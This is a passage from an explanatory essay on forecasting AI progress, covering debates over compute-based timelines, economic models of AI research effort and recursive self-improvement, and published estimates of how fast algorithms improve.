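The second claim needs more support than the ratchet provides, because the ratchet shows which way the requirement moves but not where it starts. Suppose a forecaster puts today's requirement at $10^{33}$ FLOP when it is really $10^{40}$. Two decades of discoveries could cut the true requirement by five orders of magnitude and still leave it a hundred times higher than the estimate. Something like this happened to Moravec, who could not have foreseen that the successful methods would need an enormous training phase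 before the AI did anything useful. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes this point in the 2022 review *Biological Anchors*. A new paradigm may need more compute than expected, and the right one could be decades away. Yudkowsky's case against naming a date is therefore stronger than the case for an early one.

### Karnofsky: a bound doesn't need the right method

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that Bio Anchors does not assume anyone will build AI by brute-force training. Cotra asked when that route would become affordable, expecting that somebody would by then have succeeded by it or by something cheaper. Karnofsky can therefore grant that the computing requirement depends on knowledge, and that nobody knows which method will win, while denying that forecasters can say nothing useful about the requirement. They can set an upper limit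 on it, as long as one expensive method would work. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design probably would, given decades of further innovation, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Machine learning experiments can provide evidence on that disagreement.

An upper bound gives a reason to doubt that AI will arrive much later than the stated date, but no reason to doubt that it could arrive next year. According to Alexander's review, Cotra saw reasons to treat the estimate as an upper bound and other reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate. Using it that way requires believing that the errors in the two directions roughly cancel, and Karnofsky's defence of the estimate as a bound doesn't show that they do.

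Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. He argued that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that if approaches changed more often before 2012, that may be because the field was making less progress.

### Shulman: knowledge follows hardware

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, disputed the premise that nobody can plot the growth of knowledge. In the most upvoted comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Hardware also helps researchers find better software, because it lets them run more experiments and makes it worth inventing methods that only work at scale. Shulman thought forecasters should model compute, labour and time together, but give compute "pride of place". If he is right,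 $K(t)$ largely follows $C(t)$, so forecasters can use the growth of compute, which they can plot, to estimate the growth of knowledge. Alexander sums this up as the view that once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. A research field with a constant staff still learns something every year, so labour determines the *rate* at which algorithms improve. Kosoy also asked whether old methods could match new ones with any reasonable amount of compute, for example whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot based on simple pattern matching, could ever compete with GPT-3.

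Mark Xu, another commenter, answered with a model in which each algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more helps. Beyond that range, more compute helps very little. Better algorithms mostly extend the range. Xu would then count most of the resulting progress as hardware progress, because the new algorithm lets added compute keep improving performance as it did before. But how to assign the credit is partly a matter of choice. If a system needs both a new algorithm and a thousand times more compute, neither would have achieved the result alone, and one could just as well credit the algorithm. Kosoy noticed a further assumption, that researchers find the next algorithm soon after the compute for it exists. Kosoy also thought it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

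Shulman's evidence included experiments that run old and new software on old and new machines. Christiano described one from chess. The program Fritz won the 1995 world computer championship. With the software of about 20 years later, a team could have won the same event with about one-fiftieth of the compute. With later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. That makes hardware look several times as important as software. But if the goal is to play at the 2015 level, software looks far more important, because the old programs basically can't reach that level however much compute they get.

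So the split between hardware and software depends on the level of performance at which one measures it, and no system has reached the level that matters for forecasting AI. Charlie Steiner, also in the comments, accepted that software adapts to hardware but still thought that advances in software might change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, much less predictably than hardware improves. The chess results can't rule that out, but they make it less likely that algorithms and hardware develop independently, which is the case in which Yudkowsky's argument would be strongest.

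### Sutskever's return to research

The argument has revived since 2025, this time among people who have seen scaling work. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doesn't believe it would transform everything.

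On this account, researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the compute to show that they worked, whereas now compute is plentiful and there are more companies than ideas. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip used to train AI), and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the Transformer used more than 64. Sutskever thinks the field lacks a way to make models generalise as people do. A model may train on every available programming-contest problem and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work, while a gifted student who has practised for 100 hours goes on to do well at other things.

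Patel objected that the Transformer became important only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Finding an idea may take few chips, but showing that it beats its rivals takes many, and so does building the best system with it. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in arguing that ideas matter more than compute, because he raised 3 billion dollars for a company that can't outspend its competitors. He declined to describe the ideas it is working on.

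In the interview, Sutskever says current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He soon qualified this, saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The qualified version is harder to test because it is compatible with steady progress on almost any benchmark.

### Byrnes's cheap paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI, goes much further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. He reasons that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, and powerful, because people used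 the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent science and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that training such an AI from scratch would take something like one gaming GPU, and at least a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A thousandth of that is $2 \times 10^{22}$, which a single H100 could perform in about eight months. If Byrnes is right, there has been enough compute for years and only the idea is missing, so no forecast based on effective compute could predict when such an AI will arrive. Byrnes thinks that going from a version that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent might take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all.

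Byrnes argues that one paradigm's compute curve can't be used to predict the next one's. He cites a graph from the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, in which Transformers and an older design, the LSTM, follow different curves. Xu had cited the same comparison for the opposite view, reading it as a new design taking over where the old one stops benefiting from compute. The graph fits both readings because it compares two known designs, while the dispute is about an unknown one.

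A critic replying under Byrnes's essay argued that compute would matter even if Byrnes is right that someone could eventually train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Early versions of the new algorithm would be inefficient, so a company with a huge cluster could make one useful more than a year before anyone did that, and could combine it with language models. The critic added that the essentials of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet the field still took many years to develop them.

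### Putting a date on an unknown idea

Sutskever estimates that an AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, and Byrnes says the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Both ranges include the 2030s, where the central estimates of the compute-based forecasts fall. So believing that a new idea is necessary doesn't by itself lead to a much later date.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander tries to date the unknown idea with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. A simple version that reproduces Alexander's figures gives the chance of waiting longer than another $t$ years as

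$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Transformers are nine years old, so the formula gives a median wait of nine years for an advance of that size, with a 25% chance that it comes within three years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five and a 25% chance that it takes more than 48. The formula thus gives a distribution for a date that the objection says nobody can give, but the distribution is very wide and depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander adds, much as Shulman did, that laboratories will turn to new paradigms when scaling stops working, and that scaling can then resume with the compute they already have.

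### Evidence for and against an undated shift

If a prediction says that a decisive idea will arrive at an unknown time, no year without that idea can refute it. The success of current methods wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's version either, because he allows in the essay that deep learning might get there first if it gets there soon. A series of compute-based forecasts would count against his version if they correctly predicted when particular abilities would appear and stayed accurate when the methods changed. One correct forecast would be weak evidence, because a forecast with a wide enough range can be right by luck.

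Byrnes offers a clearer test by predicting that no system based on language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. One such company would refute the prediction. Researchers could test Sutskever's claim by measuring how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, then repeating the test on larger models trained in the same way. If the number falls steadily towards the number humans need, scale is closing the gap and no idea is missing. A new method that sharply reduced the number with the same compute would support Sutskever.

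Reasoning models are the closest recent example of such a shift, but they don't settle whether knowledge or computing power matters more. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more than twice as fast with them as without them, and Sutskever suggests that the work behind the first one didn't use an especially large amount of compute. But reasoning models were built on large pretrained models and do better with more compute, as Xu would expect of a new algorithm.

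METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This counts against the expectation that progress from current methods will soon fade. It also weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models will remain research aids comparable to search engines and won't discover the next paradigm themselves. If AI does much of the search for new ideas, the growth of knowledge will depend on how much AI labour a developer can run, and therefore partly on compute.

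## The case that researchers, experiments and organisations set the pace

If the growth of knowledge depends on how much research a developer can get done, a forecaster needs to know how labour and computing power turn into better software. Bio Anchors leaves this out, since its software factor depends only on time. Economists who study AI object that software improves through experiments that people run inside companies, so a forecast should model all three. They expect software to improve more slowly if hiring slows or managers back the wrong projects, even with the same supply of chips.

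### The Jones model of idea production

Most of these economists start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the software factor, $\dot A$ is its rate of improvement and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive $\beta$ again means that ideas get harder to find. GATE and the later models use equations of this shape and differ mainly in what goes into $R$.

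The result that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived for experiment compute also holds for research effort in general. In steady growth, software improves at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of effort, where $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. Suppose this return is 1 and effort triples every year, so software also improves 3x a year. If effort growth then falls to 1.5x a year, software progress eventually slows to 1.5x as well. With training compute growing 4x a year throughout, effective compute growth falls from 12x a year to 6x. A forecaster who extrapolated the old software trend would miss this slowdown.

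Staff growth could easily slow. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At 2.5x a year, a company with 5,000 employees would have more than a million within six years.

AI labour might replace the missing hires. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers those chips could run. Progress would then speed up if the return to research were above 1 and slow down if it were below. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this return from computer chess, computer vision and language models, with central values between about 0.8 and 4. Some of these may be too high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation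 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, but it measures effort by the number of human researchers. If compute for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, so did total research effort, and the true return is lower than this measure implies.

### When researchers can replace experiments

To include both inputs, economists usually combine them with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on experiment compute $E$ and labour $L$, it is

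$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a company can make up for scarce chips with enough good researchers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits progress.

Suppose a company keeps its experiment compute at 1 and adds labour, human or AI. Its research effort changes as follows:

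| Labour | Complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |

In the middle column, effort never exceeds 2, however many researchers the company adds. Doubling the chips would raise that ceiling to 4.

The ceiling depends heavily on $\rho$. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates it for the range economists have estimated in other industries. At $\rho = -0.4$, a figure from American manufacturing, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress about six times as fast as today. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at −0.15 it is about 100 times.

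Forethought's note treats a limit below ten as implausible, because unlimited researchers with the same chips could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software. The note also points out that the economic estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. When labour doubles, the table's two columns are 1.33 and 1.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data, but when labour rises a hundredfold, they differ by a factor of 25.

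### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research itself. They assembled yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Their method assumes that companies minimise costs. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of its response reveals how well one replaces the other:

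$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $H$ is headcount, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The estimated slope of the line, $\sigma$, is 2.58. If that is right, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI researchers from accelerating progress.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu used the number of experiments near frontier scale as the input, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This may be the relevant input because, as frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

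Both answers come from the fall in wages as a share of research spending. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and if companies devote more of their budget to something as it gets cheaper, they must be using it to replace something else. That makes compute and labour substitutes. But an experiment near frontier scale was getting *more* expensive relative to wages, because frontier runs were growing so fast. Companies that devote more of their budget to something as its price rises evidently can't do without it, which makes experiments and labour complements. The dispute is therefore about whether to measure the input to research in FLOP or in frontier-sized experiments.

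The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The ratio itself also seems too low, since Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, which is nine to one rather than one to three. But an error by the same factor for every company and year wouldn't affect $\sigma$.

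Restricting the sample to DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives the same split. But the first estimate is less robust than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute.

Forethought's note argues against the second version. Over the past decade training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and the note says it didn't. This is a good objection to $\sigma = 0$, but it may not rule out a smaller degree of complementarity. Researchers may also have become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, and that improvement may not continue.

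An experiment would help more than another regression. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. As the table shows, managers would have to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 50%, so questions about a tenfold increase might be more useful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less hopeful about data in general. Its report *When AI Builds AI* says that experts disagree about whether automating AI research will lead to acceleration or a plateau, and warns that new evidence may not resolve this because the experts start from different assumptions about how research works.

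### How much better AI must speed up research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, tries to avoid the substitution problem by asking for one number: how much does research effort increase when AI becomes more capable? Their model centres on the same kind of loop as Davidson's, from software efficiency to capability to research effort and back. Progress accelerates without any additional chips or people if

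$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the response of research effort to capability and $\varepsilon_C$ is the response of capability to software efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points and that adding one point takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. With a return of 1, a 15% efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. So a one-point gain in capability can supply the extra effort needed for the next point only if it makes research about 15% more productive.

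Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the required 15%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

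The 9% may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and speeding up engineers speeds up only part of research. But it is an average over a period in which AI was improving quickly. If the speed-up had been twofold after the first 11 points and fourfold after all 16, each of the last five would have added about 15%, close to the threshold.

The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that software as a whole improves 10x a year. Using that figure instead of 3x doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than 3x a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The value of 6.5 also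 assumes that software gains affect capability in the same way as extra training compute, which would be false if those gains depend on scale.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate is consistent with the calculation, because AI can double the pace of research even if each improvement is too small to produce the next one.

Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two things: the share of tasks that AI can do, and how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only the output per chip improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and if only the share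 of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates the first from METR's time horizons and gets a return of 3.45. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1. The return for output per chip is 1.07, barely above that threshold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli declines to call this figure a probability. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

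The model assumes that chips are needed only to run AI researchers, so it leaves out the shortage of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Including that shortage could only make acceleration less likely. Tadepalli and Cunningham's group each set out to explain the software factor, but both rely heavily on an estimate of how fast it has been growing. Their work can help explain why the trend might change, but forecasters still need to measure the trend itself.

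### Why the AI Futures Project added research taste

Once AI does all the coding at a laboratory, experiments soon wait for chips, and more coders would hardly help. The laboratory could still learn more by choosing and interpreting its experiments better. For this reason, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* counts research taste separately from coding, and its forecasters expect taste to drive most of any software-only acceleration.

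Taste is enough only if AI's judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters estimate how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, and how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. On their median settings, taste alone isn't enough, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings get faster, even with no more chips and no improvement in coding.

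The evidence for these settings is thin. The forecasters had no direct record of AI's taste improving, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured one part of research taste directly by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

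This human lead is less clear than it looks, because the researchers initially agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a large gap in scores. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures whether a model agrees with experts, who may be wrong. Anthropic's comparison was more favourable to AI. In April 2026 its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

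In a METR experiment described in the same paper, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. At least on this task, more AI labour did not replace what people contributed.

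Separating taste from coding also adds parameters that nobody can measure well. METR's simpler model treats the two as one skill. That makes it easier to check, but it can't represent a company whose AI writes excellent code for badly chosen experiments.

### Organisations with plenty of chips

If organisation matters a great deal, laboratories with similar compute should get noticeably different results. Google is an obvious test because it designs its own AI chips and has enough of them to rent some to competitors. Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in August. Google was reorganising the laboratory, and three of its engineers saw power moving from London to the head office in California. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) judged Google to be far behind the frontier in language models. Gemini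 4 Argon, which Google released in October, entered the Artificial Analysis index, an independent ranking of models, in ninth place.

This shows that owning a lot of chips isn't sufficient, but not that two laboratories with equal *research* compute get different results. Google's chips also serve its search engine, its other products and its cloud customers, and the company doesn't publish how much compute went into Gemini. Renting chips to a competitor is an organisational decision, but complete data would show its effect as lower training compute at DeepMind, so compute figures already include part of what institutions do. Isolating the rest would require data on how much compute several laboratories spent on research and training, along with their results, and no public dataset has this for recent closed models.

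Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind credited its Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and to organisational investment. Google gave no estimate of how much each contributed. The laboratory's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its overall progress from AI. This supports the view that people were still setting the pace, although a company has reasons to praise its own reorganisation.

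Other people at Google have given AI more credit. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said in the same month that its models had begun helping to build their successors, according to *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Brin has also been using his influence as a founder to move resources towards the projects he considers most effective, which is an example of an executive exercising research taste. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Perhaps the situation changed in six weeks, or perhaps "major factor" is a weaker claim than a measurable speed-up. Public benchmarks can't settle this, because, as *Measuring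 AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns, they may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's *effects*. For example, a hospital may take years to reorganise around a system that already works. Their claim could be true even if effective compute predicted capability perfectly. It therefore bears on forecasts of economic transformation, including Cotra's, which defines its target by AI's impact on the world. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast of when AI will be able to do a laboratory's coding.

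### Whether talent and money follow compute

A defender of compute-based forecasts can accept that people and organisations matter and still leave them out of the model. Researchers want to work where there are chips, and investors fund the companies that have them. If talent and money follow compute closely enough, compute serves as a proxy for both, and modelling them separately adds little accuracy.

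Compute is plausibly a good proxy for the other inputs across the industry as a whole, since staff, spending and compute have all grown quickly together. But almost everything grows in a boom, so the correlation doesn't show which input leads, or whether compute would remain a good proxy if one of the others stalled.

Individual companies fit the reply less well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers were leaving within days of each other. They were Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 Transformer paper, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. Google had abundant chips, and Jumper was leaving for Anthropic, which rents chips from Google. Investors also backed Sutskever's company on the strength of his reputation, although it couldn't match its competitors' compute.

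AI companies sometimes get more chips because they have already succeeded. Anthropic's revenue helps pay for the compute it rents, and FutureSearch gave a 33% chance that Anthropic's spending on Google's cloud would exceed Gemini's revenue before 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a second feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Compute is then partly a result of good research, and a forecaster who treats it only as a cause will overestimate its effect on AI progress.

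A few departures and investments can't establish whether staff, research compute or results tend to change first. That would require quarterly records of all three at many companies, and Whitfill and Wu's panel has only yearly data on four.

The order in which talent and chips arrive may not matter much for predicting when *some* company will build an advanced AI, as long as both end up in the same place. It matters more for predicting which company will do it. The proxy would fail for the industry as a whole if the inputs stopped growing together, for instance if chip supply slowed while AI labour kept multiplying. A forecaster would then need to know how easily researchers can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from not at all to very easily.

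## How fast software improves, and whether the gain depends on scale

Forecasters disagree about how AI research works, but nearly all of them need an estimate of how fast software has been improving. Published central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year. Suppose a forecast requires a million times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 5x a year. Effective compute then reaches that level in six years if software improves 2x a year, in about five years at 3x, and in about three and a half years at 10x.

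If training compute stopped growing, a millionfold increase in effective compute would have to come entirely from better software. That would take 6 years if software improved 10x a year, almost 13 at 3x and 20 at 2x. These figures assume that software could keep improving at its old pace without larger training runs, which experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reason to doubt.

### The compute needed for a fixed score

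The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a test score and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for many levels of capability in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. For each level, Scher found the models that set a new record for the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes was a 60x reduction in compute per year, and the median was 16x. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

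Trend lines for software progress often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which xAI had released about a month earlier, but OpenAI trained it with about a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI that a line through those two points implies that software improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, every year. The estimated rate also depends on the score chosen. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

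A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for weaker algorithms with a lot of compute, so the next models to reach the same scores looked remarkably efficient. Scher's method measures how quickly others catch up with a leader, often with the help of distillation. That's the right rate for predicting when a small company will be able to match today's best model. Using it to predict when the best model will reach a new level would give a date much too early.

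### One curve through many models

The other approach is to fit a single equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the 2022 scaling law and let software multiply the useful amount of parameters and data by a factor that grows with time:

$$L = p\,(N e^{at})^{-\alpha} + q\,(D e^{bt})^{-\beta}$$

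Here $t$ is the date in years, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which software makes the use of parameters and data more efficient. They left out the loss floor $L_0$ because their data couldn't determine it precisely. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so software efficiency grows at the rate $a+b$. On their estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x, and most people round it to 3x.

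The equation assumes that software helps large and small models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change over time, so the curve can tilt as well as shift. These fitted almost as well. The historical data therefore couldn't show whether software gains depend on scale, and the estimate of 3x a year relies on the assumption that they don't.

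*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with a capability score assembled from 38 benchmarks. Its first step is to measure how much compute alone raises the score, using families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. This gives the slope $k$, here per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The second step is to attribute the remaining rise in the scores of leading models to software. With $k = 0.168$ and a remaining rise of 0.297 points a year, the annual gain is

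$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate of software progress depends heavily on $k$. The Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20, which gives 4x a year. The slope for Llama 3.1 is 0.12, so compute explains less of the progress and the estimate rises to 20x. Each family contains only four models, and the researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Interval |
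|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
| Scher, for MIRI | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Anson Ho's 2026 best guess, for Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Anson Ho is the lead author of both the 2024 estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The best guess of 10x is higher than the estimate in either, partly because it tries to include post-training, which the older estimates mostly miss. Ho also says the number might change from day to day. In the opening example, an interval from 2x to 50x puts the date anywhere from two and a half to six years away, even with the requirement and the growth of training compute fixed.

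### Better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

Ho and colleagues' equation treats every laboratory as having the same software in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate of software progress, because laboratories decide how large a model to train after learning how good their algorithms are.

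To see how, keep only the data term of the scaling law and take logarithms:

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln D - \gamma t - \beta\varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is the yearly fall in log loss for a fixed amount of data, and $\varepsilon$ is how far a laboratory's software is above or below the average for its year. The rate of software progress is $\gamma/\beta$, since dividing by $\beta$ converts the fall in loss into the growth in data that would have the same effect. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon$ directly. If laboratories with better software also use more data, the fit attributes part of software's effect to data, so the estimate of $\beta$ is too high and the estimate of software progress is too low. If they use less data, both errors are reversed.

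Both patterns are plausible. A company with excellent engineers probably also has a large dataset. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead can release the best product without an enormous training run, so it may not bother with one.

Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, their rate would be roughly nine times too high. Because the rate is exponential, dividing it by nine would reduce growth from 2.7x a year to about 12% a year. The progress forecast in the opening example would then take eight years instead of five, and almost all of it would come from chips. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

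A later dataset allows a partial check. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. After allowing for these differences, they still found that the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. Fixed differences between developers therefore don't seem to explain away fast progress.

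The check is only partial because a developer's efficiency also varies from one model to the next. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. If companies give their largest budgets to their best recipes, Whitfill's bias remains. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold at the frontier, accounted for 80–90% of performance there. Software mattered more for small models, so rates of software progress measured on them may not hold for the best models.

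### Rebuilding the gains from their parts

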